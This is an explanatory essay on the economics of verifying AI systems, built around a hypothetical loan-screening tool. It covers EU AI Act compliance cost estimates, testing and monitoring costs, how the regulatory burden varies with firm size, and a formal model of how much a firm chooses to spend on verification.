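# The cost of verifying AI systems, and whether firms with few resources can afford to operate safely

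## What does it mean to verify an AI system, and why does the cost matter?

Verification of an AI system is any work people do to establish that the system, or one of its outputs, does what it should and causes no serious harm. It ranges from a developer's tests of a new model before release to a clerk's review of one automated decision. This work takes money, computing power or skilled people's time, and part of the cost is about the same for a firm with a dozen staff as for one with ten thousand. One argument in AI governance holds that this cost, through competition between firms, leads to public harm and then to stricter law, and that cheaper verification would prevent both.

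In a hypothetical case, two firms sell software that screens loan applications. One has twelve employees, and the other is a large company with its own testing and legal departments. Both rent the same language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, from the same provider instead of training their own. They add their own instructions and scoring rules and sell the result to banks and other lenders. The software reads an application and its supporting documents, then recommends approval, refusal or review by a person. A wrong recommendation may lead a lender to refuse people who would have repaid, or to approve loans that borrowers cannot repay.

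The provider here is the developer, the firm that builds the model. A deployer adapts the model or puts it to use, so both software firms are deployers, and so is a lender that runs the tool on its applicants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "developer" more broadly to include anyone who adapts a model, and would call the two software firms "downstream" developers. The narrower sense suits a discussion of cost better, because a firm that trained a model and a firm that rents it know different things and face different costs.

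### What there is to check

The provider can test the model for accuracy, for unequal treatment of groups, and for how easily a dishonest applicant could mislead it. The two software firms can repeat some of these tests by sending the model inputs and reading its answers, but they cannot see its training data or inner workings. Even the provider's knowledge is limited. In mature safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust figures of that kind for whether an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

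The product needs checks of its own, because a good model can sit inside a bad product. Bank supervisors know the problem from older statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a joint text with two other US regulators, warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk when people misapply it. It also treats a buyer's own adjustments to a bought-in model as something to evaluate during validation, the supervisors' word for checking that a model performs as expected. Suppose the twelve-person firm tuned its scoring rules on salaried applicants, and a lender then uses the tool on seasonal farm workers. Nothing in the model has changed, yet the earlier tests no longer cover what the tool is doing. (The guidance is not binding, concerns mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets, and leaves generative AI out of its scope,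 so it fits the loan tool only by analogy.)

Verifying individual outputs raises a different difficulty. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that AI systems typically do not give the same response every time to the same input. The tool might approve an applicant on Monday and refuse her on Tuesday on identical papers. A low average error rate does not show whether the refusal was right, so somebody has to review her file to find out.

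*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the cost of such a check as *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is the expert's pay, *t* is the delay before the outcome is known, and *S* is the expert's stock of experience. Pay rises with experience, so using a more experienced expert does not always lower the cost. The delay matters a good deal for loans. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound, and may never learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

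Verifying an AI system also means monitoring it after release. Rao and colleagues sort what to monitor into six groups: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, whether users understand it and get good output from it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. Their list comes from three workshops and a review of 87 papers, so it reflects what practitioners worry about and is not a count of failures. Some of these failures would not show up in any test of the model. If a lender's staff stop reading the reasons for a recommendation and just click "accept", the human review that the designers relied on no longer happens, even though the software runs exactly as before.

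### Who can check, and how long a check holds

The firm that makes an AI system knows it best but also has the most to gain from a favourable result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-assessment in other industries. Customers have the advantage of seeing how the system performs in use. A lender, for example, sees the real applicants and, eventually, whether they repay. The Federal Reserve accordingly describes it as sound practice for a bank to validate a vendor's model, using its own staff or outside help, even when the vendor does not share its code and data.

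An independent auditor has less of a stake in the result than a firm checking its own system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* bases its case for outside auditors on this conflict of interest, and sets out a matrix of who should be involved at each stage of a system's life. The scheme was tested on only two systems, one of them a tool for allocating housing in a public agency, and in six interviews with experts. Auditors can also supply skills that a small firm lacks, a role that the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) stresses. The roadmap lists obstacles to their work, including clients who withhold information to protect commercial secrets or because they fear sharing too much. Governments can compel disclosure and take a product off the market, but Brundage and colleagues would not rely on them alone for the expertise and speed the work requires.

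In the loan case, no one party has all the facts. The provider knows how it trained the model, the software firm knows what it added, and the lender knows who repaid. Part of the cost of verification is therefore getting information from the other parties, and the large rival may have the bargaining power to get information from the provider that the twelve-person firm cannot.

A check also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and its users' habits all change. They want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions fail. They are writing about developers of the most capable models, but a deployer has even less control, since its product can change without anyone at the firm touching it. Say the twelve-person firm tests its tool in March.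 In April the provider replaces the model with a new version, in June the firm rewrites its instructions, and in September interest rates rise and a different set of people starts applying for loans. By then, both the tool and the applicants differ from those in the March test. The firm could rerun a fixed set of test applications after each update, which would catch many changes in the tool but none in the applicants. Catalini and colleagues treat alignment, which means keeping an AI system's behaviour in line with what people intend, as continuing maintenance rather than something to specify once.

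### Fixed costs and per-use costs

A fixed cost does not grow with how much a firm sells. Designing a test suite, writing procedures, employing someone who understands lending law and paying for an audit are mostly fixed costs. Reviewing individual recommendations is a per-use cost, which rises with every application a person has to read. If *F* is the fixed cost for a year, *v* the per-use cost and *n* the number of applications, verification costs an average of *F*/*n* + *v* per application.

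Invented figures show how much the first term matters. Suppose both firms spend $200,000 a year on fixed checks and 50 cents per application on reviews. The twelve-person firm screens 20,000 applications a year, so it pays $10.50 to verify each one. The rival screens two million and pays 60 cents. Now suppose the provider updates the model four times a year, and each update forces both firms to redo half of the fixed work. Each firm's fixed cost triples to $600,000, which raises the cost per application to $30.50 for the small firm and 80 cents for the rival. The same updates therefore add $20 per application for the small firm but only 20 cents for the large one.

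This calculation somewhat understates the large firm's costs, because a company with more products in more countries has more to check, so its *F* would be higher. Establishing what firms actually pay requires evidence. A firm is under-resourced if it lacks the money, staff or expertise for the verification its use of AI requires, and size is an imperfect guide to this. A big manufacturer with a single AI specialist may be under-resourced, while a firm of twelve former bank examiners may have all the expertise it needs.

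### Being safe, showing it, and who bears the harm

A system can be safe without anyone being able to show that it is. Assurance is evidence, usually set out for an outsider, that justifies a stated degree of confidence in a system's safety. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* traces the word to accountancy and uses it for the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. Communicating this to others takes extra work. An engineer who has watched the loan tool for a year may be rightly sure that it is safe but still have no evidence that a bank's risk department would accept.

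Engineers in dangerous industries often present such evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment" (standard wording quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a study of Chinese safety terminology, breaks the demand for assurance into four questions: which claim, within which system boundary, against which class of risk, and on what evidence. "Our loan tool is safe" specifies none of these. A usable claim might be that the tool wrongly refuses fewer than a stated share of creditworthy applicants, based on a test against past loans. The tool here would mean the model together with the firm's instructions and scoring rules, but not the lender's staff.

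The degree of confidence can vary too. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of leading developers. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

The difference between safety and assurance matters commercially, because lenders who cannot tell a careful product from a careless one will not pay more for care. The twelve-person firm then recovers nothing of what it spent on checks. A firm with a compliance department may also produce impressive paperwork for a poor tool, which is why Brundage and colleagues worry about audits becoming a checkbox exercise.

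Some of the harm from a poor tool falls on the lender, who can demand a lower price or a better contract, but a wrongly refused applicant has no part in the sale. Economists call the applicant's harm an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a decision and that the price does not reflect. Bengio and colleagues describe many potential harms from AI as externalities. They add that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, as a mistaken refusal among thousands of correct ones would be. Liability law can make the firm pay for some of the harm.

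Externalities can also be good. Both software firms rent the same model, so if one finds a fault and publishes it, the other benefits without paying for the search. Each firm therefore has a reason to search less than the two would if they decided together.

Competition may make matters worse. Bengio and colleagues use "race to the bottom" for competition that drives actors to cut safety precautions step by step. In a stricter sense, each firm lowers its safety effort because its rivals do or may, and all end up worse off than if they had agreed not to. Suppose two firms each test every release for six weeks. One cuts to three weeks and ships sooner, and the other follows to keep its customers. Their market shares return to where they began, but both firms now have a higher chance of a scandal. Both would prefer to test for six weeks, but neither can count on the other to do so. Dropping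 a useless test is not a race to the bottom, because it leaves nobody worse off.

### The argument in five claims

The full argument from cost to regulation, and from there to a remedy, consists of five claims.

1. Verifying an AI system well enough for its use is costly, and the cost returns when the system changes.
2. That cost weighs more heavily on under-resourced firms than on others.
3. Competition makes such firms skip verification that they would otherwise carry out.
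4. The harm that follows leads governments to tighten the rules for all firms, including the careful ones.
5. Cheaper verification would break this chain, because firms would then check their systems and prevent the harm.

Each of these can fail while the rest hold. Verification might be expensive in total but cost small deployers little, if the provider did most of the work once and shared the results with its customers. Even if the cost to small deployers were high, they might not skip checks. The twelve-person firm could raise its prices, sell only to lenders with simple needs, or leave the market. Competition could also work in the opposite direction, as it generally does in the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), where several firms build on one provider's AI. Harm might lead to lawsuits against the firm responsible but no new legislation, or legislators might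 act after a failure at the large rival, in which case the weak firms would not be the cause.

Lowering the price of checks helps if the twelve-person firm skips them because it cannot pay, but does little if the firm skips them because it bears almost none of the harm. In that case even a free check has little appeal, and may look like a liability, because a firm that finds a fault must either repair it or keep a record that a court might later read.

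The consequences also depend on which claim is false. If harm never leads to stricter rules, cheap verification would still protect loan applicants, but careful firms would have one less reason to help pay for it. If something other than competition stops weak firms from checking their systems, an agreement among rivals to keep up their testing would do little, but helping weak firms pay for verification might do a great deal.

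## What does verification cost, and do small firms pay more?

Selling an AI system involves three kinds of verification cost: satisfying the law, testing the system before release, and checking it while customers use it. In the loan case, the twelve-person firm pays most of the legal bill, the model's developer pays for much of the testing, and the lender pays staff to review recommendations. A low figure for one of these costs doesn't show that the others are low. Published estimates of the legal cost alone range from about €10,000 to €400,000 for one system, although both figures trace back to the same study.

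### The legal bill under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, including tools that judge whether a person is creditworthy. Most of these duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever puts the finished system on the market. The twelve-person firm rents its model, but it would still be a provider if it sold its tool in the EU. It would have to control the quality of its data, document the system, inform its customers, make human oversight possible, and show that the tool is accurate and robust. It would also need documented procedures for design, testing, records and correction (a "quality management system"), and would have to carry out a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets the legal requirements.

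All estimates of what it costs to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk duties are forecasts, because the duties have not yet started. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Most of the forecasts rest on work that the European Commission ordered before it proposed the Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how many hours each new duty would take and multiplied the hours by a wage. The team came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. For an average AI system, which they assumed cost €170,000 to develop, the five main duties came to these amounts:

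- quality of data: €2,763
- documentation and record-keeping: €4,390
- information for users: €3,627
- accuracy and robustness: €10,733
- human oversight: €7,764

The sum is €29,277, or about 17% of €170,000.

The Commission used the same five figures to reach a much smaller total. It left out accuracy testing, reasoning that a competent firm does this anyway, and human oversight, which it counted as a cost to the customer. The other three items add up to €10,780, which became the Commission's "theoretical maximum" of around €10,000 per system. It expected the real cost to be nearer €6,000 or €7,000, because firms would do some of this work without a law. Even that is a lot for a very small firm. By the Commission's count, the average EU business with fewer than ten employees adds about €69,000 of value a year.

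The €10,000 does not include setting up a quality management system. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) estimates that this costs €193,000 to €330,000 for a firm that has none, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Whether a firm already has such a system therefore affects its compliance costs far more than any of the five duties. Makers of medical devices usually have one because older product law requires it, but young software companies often do not.

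The assumed development cost of €170,000 may also be out of date. Renda and colleagues finished their manuscript in April 2021, when a firm building an AI product usually had to train a model. A firm that now rents a model might build a loan tool for €30,000. If documenting the tool takes as many hours as before, the same €10,780 compliance cost would be 36% of the development cost instead of 6%.

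### The dispute over €31 billion and €400,000

Mueller, a critic of the Act, made the study famous. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 press release for a report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, he predicted costs of €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and almost 20% less investment in AI. He wrote that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product and lose about 40% of its profits.

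CEPS replied that Mueller had misused its numbers, and it was right about the €31 billion. The annual figure of €10.9 billion is 17% of about €64 billion, close to the top of the range the Commission expected for all AI investment in the EU by 2025. Mueller had in effect applied the full overhead to every AI product in Europe. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total and the Commission estimated at 5% to 15%. That correction alone reduces the €31 billion to about €3 billion. The true figure would be lower still, because the full 17% applies only to a firm that doesn't already meet any of the requirements.

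CEPS also objected to how Mueller counted high-risk activity. He treated whole sectors, such as education and health, as high-risk, and so counted more than a third of the economy. The Act lists only particular uses within those sectors, such as software that decides who gets a university place. Most other software in a university is not on the list.

The €400,000 figure is better supported. CEPS guessed that Mueller had added two of CEPS's own numbers, its upper estimate of €330,000 for setting up a quality management system and €71,400 for one year's maintenance. It conceded that these are "relevant costs, especially for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises), but objected that a firm pays them in full only if it starts with no such system, and that they fall for later products once the system exists. According to Tech Monitor, an EU official also called the claim false because the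 Center had confused the Commission's impact assessment with the study behind it. The official was right about the citation, but the error does not change the amount. For a small firm that has no quality management system and takes on a high-risk product, €400,000 is the top of CEPS's range for the first year.

Estimates of what the law would cost a small firm depend heavily on method. A study summarised on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform modelled the cost to one small firm under the Act as first proposed. When the researchers derived compliance costs from the total value of the AI market, the estimate was about €4 million. When they added up the firm's software development and the compliance work its own research required, it was €301,200. The lower figure is more believable because it starts from tasks that somebody would have to do, and it falls within the range CEPS gives for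 a quality management system. Help from publicly funded innovation hubs and testing sites lowered it to €229,444, a saving of about 24%.

### What the Commission says now

The Commission has since acknowledged that several costs could be higher than it first calculated, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. In its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the European Commission writes that there are "no reliable calculations" of what compliance costs businesses, because most of the Act did not yet apply. It repeats the maximum of €10,000 and adds €3,000 to €7,500 for the smaller group of systems that an outside body must assess.

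The officials give two reasons why firms may pay more. One is the delay in technical standards. A harmonised standard sets out in detail what counts as compliance, and a firm that follows it is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. Without standards, each firm has to work out for itself what "sufficiently accurate" means for its product, and it may have to hire an outside assessor when it could otherwise have assessed itself. The officials estimate that the lack of standards would raise compliance and verification costs by 34% on average.

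That average has a weak basis. It comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act before it bound them, so their answers were guesses. Only 44 companies responded, and nearly half of those had more than 750 employees. On the expected increase, 20% of respondents chose over 80%, 13.33% chose 50% to 80%, 26.67% chose 20% to 50%, and the remaining 40% gave no figure. Those percentages are only possible if 15 or 30 of the 44 companies answered the question. The average is exactly 34% if one uses 80% for the top band and the midpoint of the other two, and counts everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving those companies out raises the average to about 57%.

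The other reason is that, after the first estimate, legislators added a duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they work with. It covered every firm that provides or uses AI, whatever the risk. In the same survey, 36% of respondents put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and about 28% put it higher. The officials settled on an average of €1,000 per company, because training costs grow with the number of staff and large companies dominated the sample. They also proposed to remove the duty from firms. A cost that rises with headcount does not particularly disadvantage small firms.

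Small firms complained more about confusion than about money. In a separate European Commission panel of small and medium-sized enterprises, 30% named uncertainty about which rules apply to them as a difficulty, 18% named access to standards and guidance, and 12% named a lack of resources. But resolving that uncertainty also costs money. A lawyer takes about as long to find out whether a law applies to a company with one customer as to a company with a thousand, and a large company may already have a lawyer on its payroll.

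### The same bill at different sizes

A fixed cost can take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue than a large firm's. By CEPS's figures, setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for three years costs between €407,200 and €544,200. The table compares that cost with three years of revenue for firms of different sizes.

| Annual revenue | Revenue over three years | Set-up plus three years' upkeep, as a share |
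|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €3 million | 13.6% to 18.1% |
| €10 million | €30 million | 1.4% to 1.8% |
| €100 million | €300 million | 0.14% to 0.18% |

Few firms could spend 14% to 18% of revenue for three years and stay profitable, but the same expense would barely affect a firm a hundred times larger.

The comparison assumes that both firms pay the same amount, although the larger one has more to cover. If the larger firm's system cost ten times as much, it would still pay only 1.4% to 1.8% of revenue, a tenth of the small firm's share. The small firm would also pay much less if it already had a quality management system, perhaps because it sells to hospitals. It would avoid the set-up cost and pay only to adapt its procedures. Even the full €71,400 a year for upkeep would be about 7% of revenue, and the firm would already have been spending some of that. The Act also lets the smallest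 firms run a simpler system, which CEPS's figures do not reflect.

Large firms have no such advantage with some legal costs. The Commission pointed out in 2021 that most of the costs in its €10,000 figure recur with every new AI system, so a company with twenty systems pays them twenty times. It added that suppliers of any size may have to repeat the work for each customer if they build each one a separate tool. Large firms therefore benefit most from scale in what they set up once and use for every system, and in products they can sell unchanged to many customers.

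### Testing before release

The best-known estimate of what testing costs developers of the largest models is an old one. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, Wilson (2024) estimated that a good set of evaluations before release would cost around $235,000. These could include attempts by testers to misuse the model, automated tests for particular risks, and studies of how much the model helps a person with a dangerous task. She compared this with the estimated cost of training Google's Gemini ($191 million, of which testing would be 0.12%) and OpenAI's GPT-4 ($78 million, of which it would be 0.3%).

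Wilson, an analyst at the Center for AI Policy who was arguing for mandatory testing, called her estimate "back-of-the-napkin math", but her conclusion would hold even if her figures were far off. A developer that repeated the whole set of tests every month, because results soon go out of date, would spend $2.8 million a year, which is still only 1.5% of what Gemini cost to train. The estimate leaves out what happens after a test finds a problem. Engineers then have to repair the model and test it again while a competitor may be releasing its own, and that delay could cost a leading developer far more than the tests.

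The 2024 estimate of $235,000 is not a reliable price for 2026. Models now work through much longer tasks, which raises the price because each trial takes more computing time and the people who judge the results need more skill. More of the tests also run automatically, which lowers the price, and the 2024 estimate cannot show which effect is larger.

The twelve-person firm could not afford the same bill, which would take nearly a quarter of its annual revenue if it earns $1 million. But the firm has little reason to pay it. Wilson distinguishes dangers that come with the model itself from those that arise in a particular use, such as bias in hiring, and she would leave the second kind to later stages of development and deployment. If the developer has tested whether the model helps people build weapons, a firm that sells loan software does not need to repeat that test. It does need to test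 whether its own tool wrongly rejects loan applicants, which the developer cannot do for it.

The nearest published figure for that narrower job is Renda and colleagues' estimate of €10,733 for accuracy and robustness. It is for a firm that has done none of this work, and it predates today's language models. If a loan tool gives different answers to the same application, testers need to run each test case many times and compare the results with past loans whose outcomes are known. A lender has such records, but a new software firm may have to buy them or persuade a customer to share them, and an estimate based on staff hours leaves out that expense.

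### Checking in operation

Once the tool is in use, the main cost is people's time. The €7,764 for human oversight is an annual figure, which the Commission described as about a tenth of one full-time employee. In its 2025 document, the Commission priced an hour of work in information services at €40, so €7,764 buys 194 hours. The twelve-person firm's tool handles 20,000 applications a year, which leaves 35 seconds for each, enough to glance at a recommendation but not to read an applicant's papers.

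A five-minute review would cost €3.33 per application at the same wage, or about €67,000 a year for the small firm's tool. The large rival's tool handles two million applications, so reviewing them all would cost about €6.7 million. The cost per application would be lower for the rival only if it could safely review a smaller share of them. Over three years, careful review would cost about €200,000 for the small firm's tool, as much as the cheapest quality management system on CEPS's estimate. For the rival's tool it would cost €20 million, many times any legal bill in the published estimates. In practice the lenders would pay most of this, because their staff make the final decision, and small and large lenders would pay about the same per application.

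Monitoring a system over time has a larger fixed cost. The Commission expected record-keeping to cost users almost nothing, since the provider builds logging into the product. But logs are of little use until someone decides what to measure, sets a threshold for concern, and reviews the results. This takes a similar amount of work for twenty thousand applications as for two million, and the published estimates for the AI Act include no separate figure for it.

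Developers initially bear the cost of safety filters, which are programs that scan users' messages and a model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), at the AI developer Anthropic and elsewhere, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their filters added 23.7% to the computing cost of running a model and made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic has since reported much cheaper designs. Developers recover the cost through the price they charge for each use, so small customers pay in proportion to how much they use the model.

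### Do small firms pay more under other rules?

Regulation in general is a useful comparison because economists have measured what firms spend on complying with it. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to compliance. The researchers rated how closely 19,636 tasks from different occupations relate to complying with government rules, then combined the ratings with confidential wage data on about 1.2 million US workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average share was 1.34% on their strictest definition and 3.33% on a broad one that includes taxes. The total across the economy was as much as $239 billion in 2014.

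Mid-sized firms, not small ones, spent the largest share on compliance. The share rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. In the version that Trebbi and Zhang later published in *The Review of Financial Studies*, firms of around 500 employees spent a share about 47% greater than the smallest firms did and 18% greater than the largest did. The largest firms therefore spent a share roughly 25% greater than the smallest. The pattern held when Trebbi and colleagues compared firms within the same industry and state, and when they followed the same firm as it changed size. In 14 million job advertisements, mid-sized firms also asked for more compliance skills than other firms did for the same occupation.

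Two causes seem to explain why the burden rises with firm size and then falls. Many US rules exempt small firms or ask less of them, so the burden grows as a firm passes each threshold. Very large firms hire specialists to handle compliance for the whole company, which is cheaper than spreading the task among many employees. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that less strict inspection of small firms played a role. Fortune (2024) described the result for a growing business as "a big hill to climb" after an easy entry. KIBV (2026), the German AI industry association, similarly argues that under the AI Act, companies that have just outgrown the legal definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise lose its privileges but still have the same difficulties with compliance and capital. KIBV represents companies that would gain from wider relief, but the American data give its argument some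 support.

This evidence shows what firms spend, which can differ from what safe operation would require, so it does not necessarily contradict the claim that verification weighs most on small firms. A firm that the law exempts spends nothing, but its product may be as dangerous as before. Exempting the twelve-person firm would remove its paperwork, but its tool would still refuse the wrong applicants just as often.

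Trebbi and colleagues also did not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and building a compliance system, which they say may be a substantial barrier. In CEPS's figures, setting up a quality management system accounts for roughly half to three-fifths of the total cost over three years. The sample used by Trebbi and colleagues also includes only existing firms, so it misses founders who gave up because of the set-up cost, which matters for new industries. The American data are good evidence against a general rule that small firms pay more for compliance, but these limits make them weaker evidence about a law that requires an expensive system before the first sale.

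The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to that case. It has applied since May 2018 to firms of every size that handle personal data, with few exemptions. In a 2019 survey by the website GDPR.EU, 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on compliance in the first year, and 16% had spent more than €50,000. For some of these firms, the GDPR alone cost more than the Commission's maximum for an AI system.

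*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring traffic. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, above all Google and Facebook, and concentration in this market rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The suppliers' compliance costs may have had little to do with the change, since website owners who worry about liability may feel safer with a famous supplier. A small AI firm could lose customers for the same reason, even after paying for every check.

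Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019, and concluded that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the entry of new ones. Part of that fall probably reflects lost income, because the law also restricts how firms may use the data they collect. A duty to verify a loan tool would not remove a source of revenue, so the effect of verification costs alone should be smaller.

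Many of the apps' makers withdrew the product or never launched it, instead of carrying on without complying. A firm that does this loses its business, but it does not put an unchecked system into use. People who argue from cost to regulation tend to overlook this response.

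## When does it pay a single firm to skip verification?

A firm gains by skipping a check whenever the check costs more than the losses it would spare the firm. Those losses can be far smaller than the harm the product does, because other people may bear much of that harm. Catalini and colleagues express this choice as a formula. Older economic ideas about firms too poor to pay for the accidents they cause, and about goods whose quality buyers cannot see, help explain when spending nothing on checks is cheapest for the firm.

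### Cheap to automate, expensive to check

In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the cost to automate a task equals its difficulty divided by the product of computing power and knowledge, where knowledge includes both public science and a firm's private data. Doubling computing power therefore halves this cost. The cost of checking is *w* × *t* / *S* (pay times delay, divided by experience), which does not include computing power. Suppose a loan tool uses 40 cents of computing per application and a five-minute review costs €3.33, as estimated earlier. The review makes up 89% of the total. After computing power doubles twice, the tool uses 10 cents of computing and the review makes up 97%.

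In the model, a task is automatable when a machine can do it for less than a person's wage. It is verifiable when checking it costs less than *B*, the most anyone will pay for the check. These two tests divide work into four zones.

| Zone | Cheaper to automate than to pay a person? | Affordable to check? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Short code that a programmer can test at once |
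| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Loan refusals that nobody follows up |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing which start-up to fund |

A task's zone depends on the ceiling as well as on the task. A lender that expects to lose €5 on each unreviewed application will pay €3.33 for a review, so its loan decisions are in the safe industrial zone. If it expects to lose only €2, it will skip the review, and the same decisions fall in the runaway risk zone.

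The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are automatable minus the share that are verifiable. It summarises how far what AI agents can do exceeds what people can check, but it can mislead. If 40% of tasks are automatable, 60% are verifiable and 20% are both, the gap is minus 20 points, yet a fifth of all tasks are still in the "runaway risk zone", where they are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the danger depends on the size of that zone.

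Catalini and colleagues base their prediction that the gap will widen on the form of the two formulas, not on data. Computing power lowers one cost and is assumed not to affect the other. But better tools could make checking cheaper too, by revealing errors sooner or letting an expert review more work in an hour, and they count such tools among their main remedies. They are much warier of using AI to check AI, since both may miss the same errors. They also expect expertise to become scarcer, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, and firms are automating the tasks juniors used to do. They cite a 2025 study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but the study doesn't show whether fewer people will be able to check AI systems in ten years.

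### How much a firm chooses to spend

The four zones take the ceiling on checking as given. Later in the paper, Catalini and colleagues let the firm choose *B*, now meaning its verification budget. The firm picks the *B* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*C*(*B*) + *ℓ* × (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*(*B*)) × *L*

*C*(*B*) is the cost of the checks. The rest is the loss the firm expects from work it has not checked. *L* is the scale of deployment, such as the number of loan applications a year. The verified share, *s*, is the fraction of that work the firm has adequately checked, and it rises with *B*. Alignment, *τ*, runs from 0 to 1, so 1 − *τ* can stand for the fraction of the system's output that is faulty. Priced liability, *ℓ*, is what the firm itself expects to lose from each fault that gets through, whether through court awards, insurance, penalties or lost business.

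The twelve-person firm handles 20,000 applications a year. If 5% of the tool's recommendations are faulty and each uncaught fault has a 1 in 500 chance of leading to a €20,000 claim, the expected loss per uncaught fault, *ℓ*, is €40. With no checks, the firm would expect 1,000 faults and a loss of €40,000 a year.

The budget is right for the firm when one more euro of checking avoids exactly one euro of expected loss. Economists call this the first-order condition:

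*C*′(*B*) = *ℓ* × (1 − *τ*) × *L* × *s*′(*B*)

The left side is the cost of slightly more checking. On the right, *s*′(*B*) is the extra share of work that this checking covers, and the other terms convert that share into money. Each extra euro normally achieves less than the one before, because a firm starts with the checks that find the most faults. If *ℓ* or *L* rises, the right side is larger at every level of spending, so the firm increases *B* until the two sides are equal again. If *τ* rises, there are fewer faults to find, so the right side shrinks and the firm reduces *B*. If even the first euro avoids less than a euro of loss, the firm spends nothing.

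These directions follow from the mathematics, but Catalini and colleagues do not estimate *ℓ*, *τ* or *s* for any firm or industry, so the model cannot show how many firms are at or near zero. They also take wages and the growth of computing power as given, and describe this part of the paper as a sketch, with the full treatment to follow in an updated version.

The historical cases do not fill that gap. One is Zillow, the American property company, whose pricing model led it to overpay for houses until it closed its house-buying business in 2021. Zillow had bought the houses with its own money, so it bore the losses. It had a strong financial reason to check the model and still got the prices wrong, so the case is not an example of low liability.

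The formula also leaves out revenue. Catalini and colleagues derive it from a fuller account of profit, in which only checked work adds to what the firm can sell, but they drop that benefit when they isolate the choice of *B*. The formula is therefore accurate for a firm whose customers pay the same whether or not it checks its work, and it understates the incentive to check for any other firm.

### A worked example

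All the figures in this example are invented. Write *D* for *ℓ*(1 − *τ*)*L*, the yearly loss a firm would expect if it checked nothing. Let *C*(*B*) = *B*, so that the budget is simply the money spent, and let *s* = 1 − e^(−*kB*), where *k* measures how effective each euro is. With *k* = 1/€50,000, each €50,000 covers about 63% of whatever was still unchecked. The firm then minimises *B* + *D*e^(−*kB*), which gives

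*B* = ln(*kD*)/*k* if *kD* is greater than 1, and *B* = 0 otherwise.

When the firm spends on verification, its verified share is 1 − 1/(*kD*). The table compares a firm with little to lose and a firm with a lot to lose, before and after verification becomes twice as effective per euro.

| Expected loss with no checks (*D*) | Spending and share checked | With verification twice as effective |
|---|---|---|
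| €40,000 | nothing, 0% | about €11,750, 37.5% |
| €1 million | about €150,000, 95% | about €92,000, 97.5% |

At first, the twelve-person firm spends nothing on verification, because its first euro would avoid only 80 cents of loss. That would also be the right decision for society if the total harm were €40,000. But if each faulty recommendation does €2,000 of damage, mostly to applicants, the total is €2 million a year. The best budget for society would then be about €184,000, enough to check 97.5% of the work.

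Doubling the effectiveness of verification raises the small firm's verified share from zero to 37.5%. The large firm was already checking nearly everything, so it mostly saves money. In this example, doubling priced liability, *D*, has the same effect on the verified share as doubling effectiveness, *k*, because the share depends only on the product *kD*. However, the small firm would pay about €23,500 for those checks instead of €11,750. More effective verification makes less difference to a firm that expects to lose almost nothing. With a *D* of €5,000, verification would have to become more than ten times as effective before the firm spent anything on it, and with a *D* of zero, no improvement would be enough.

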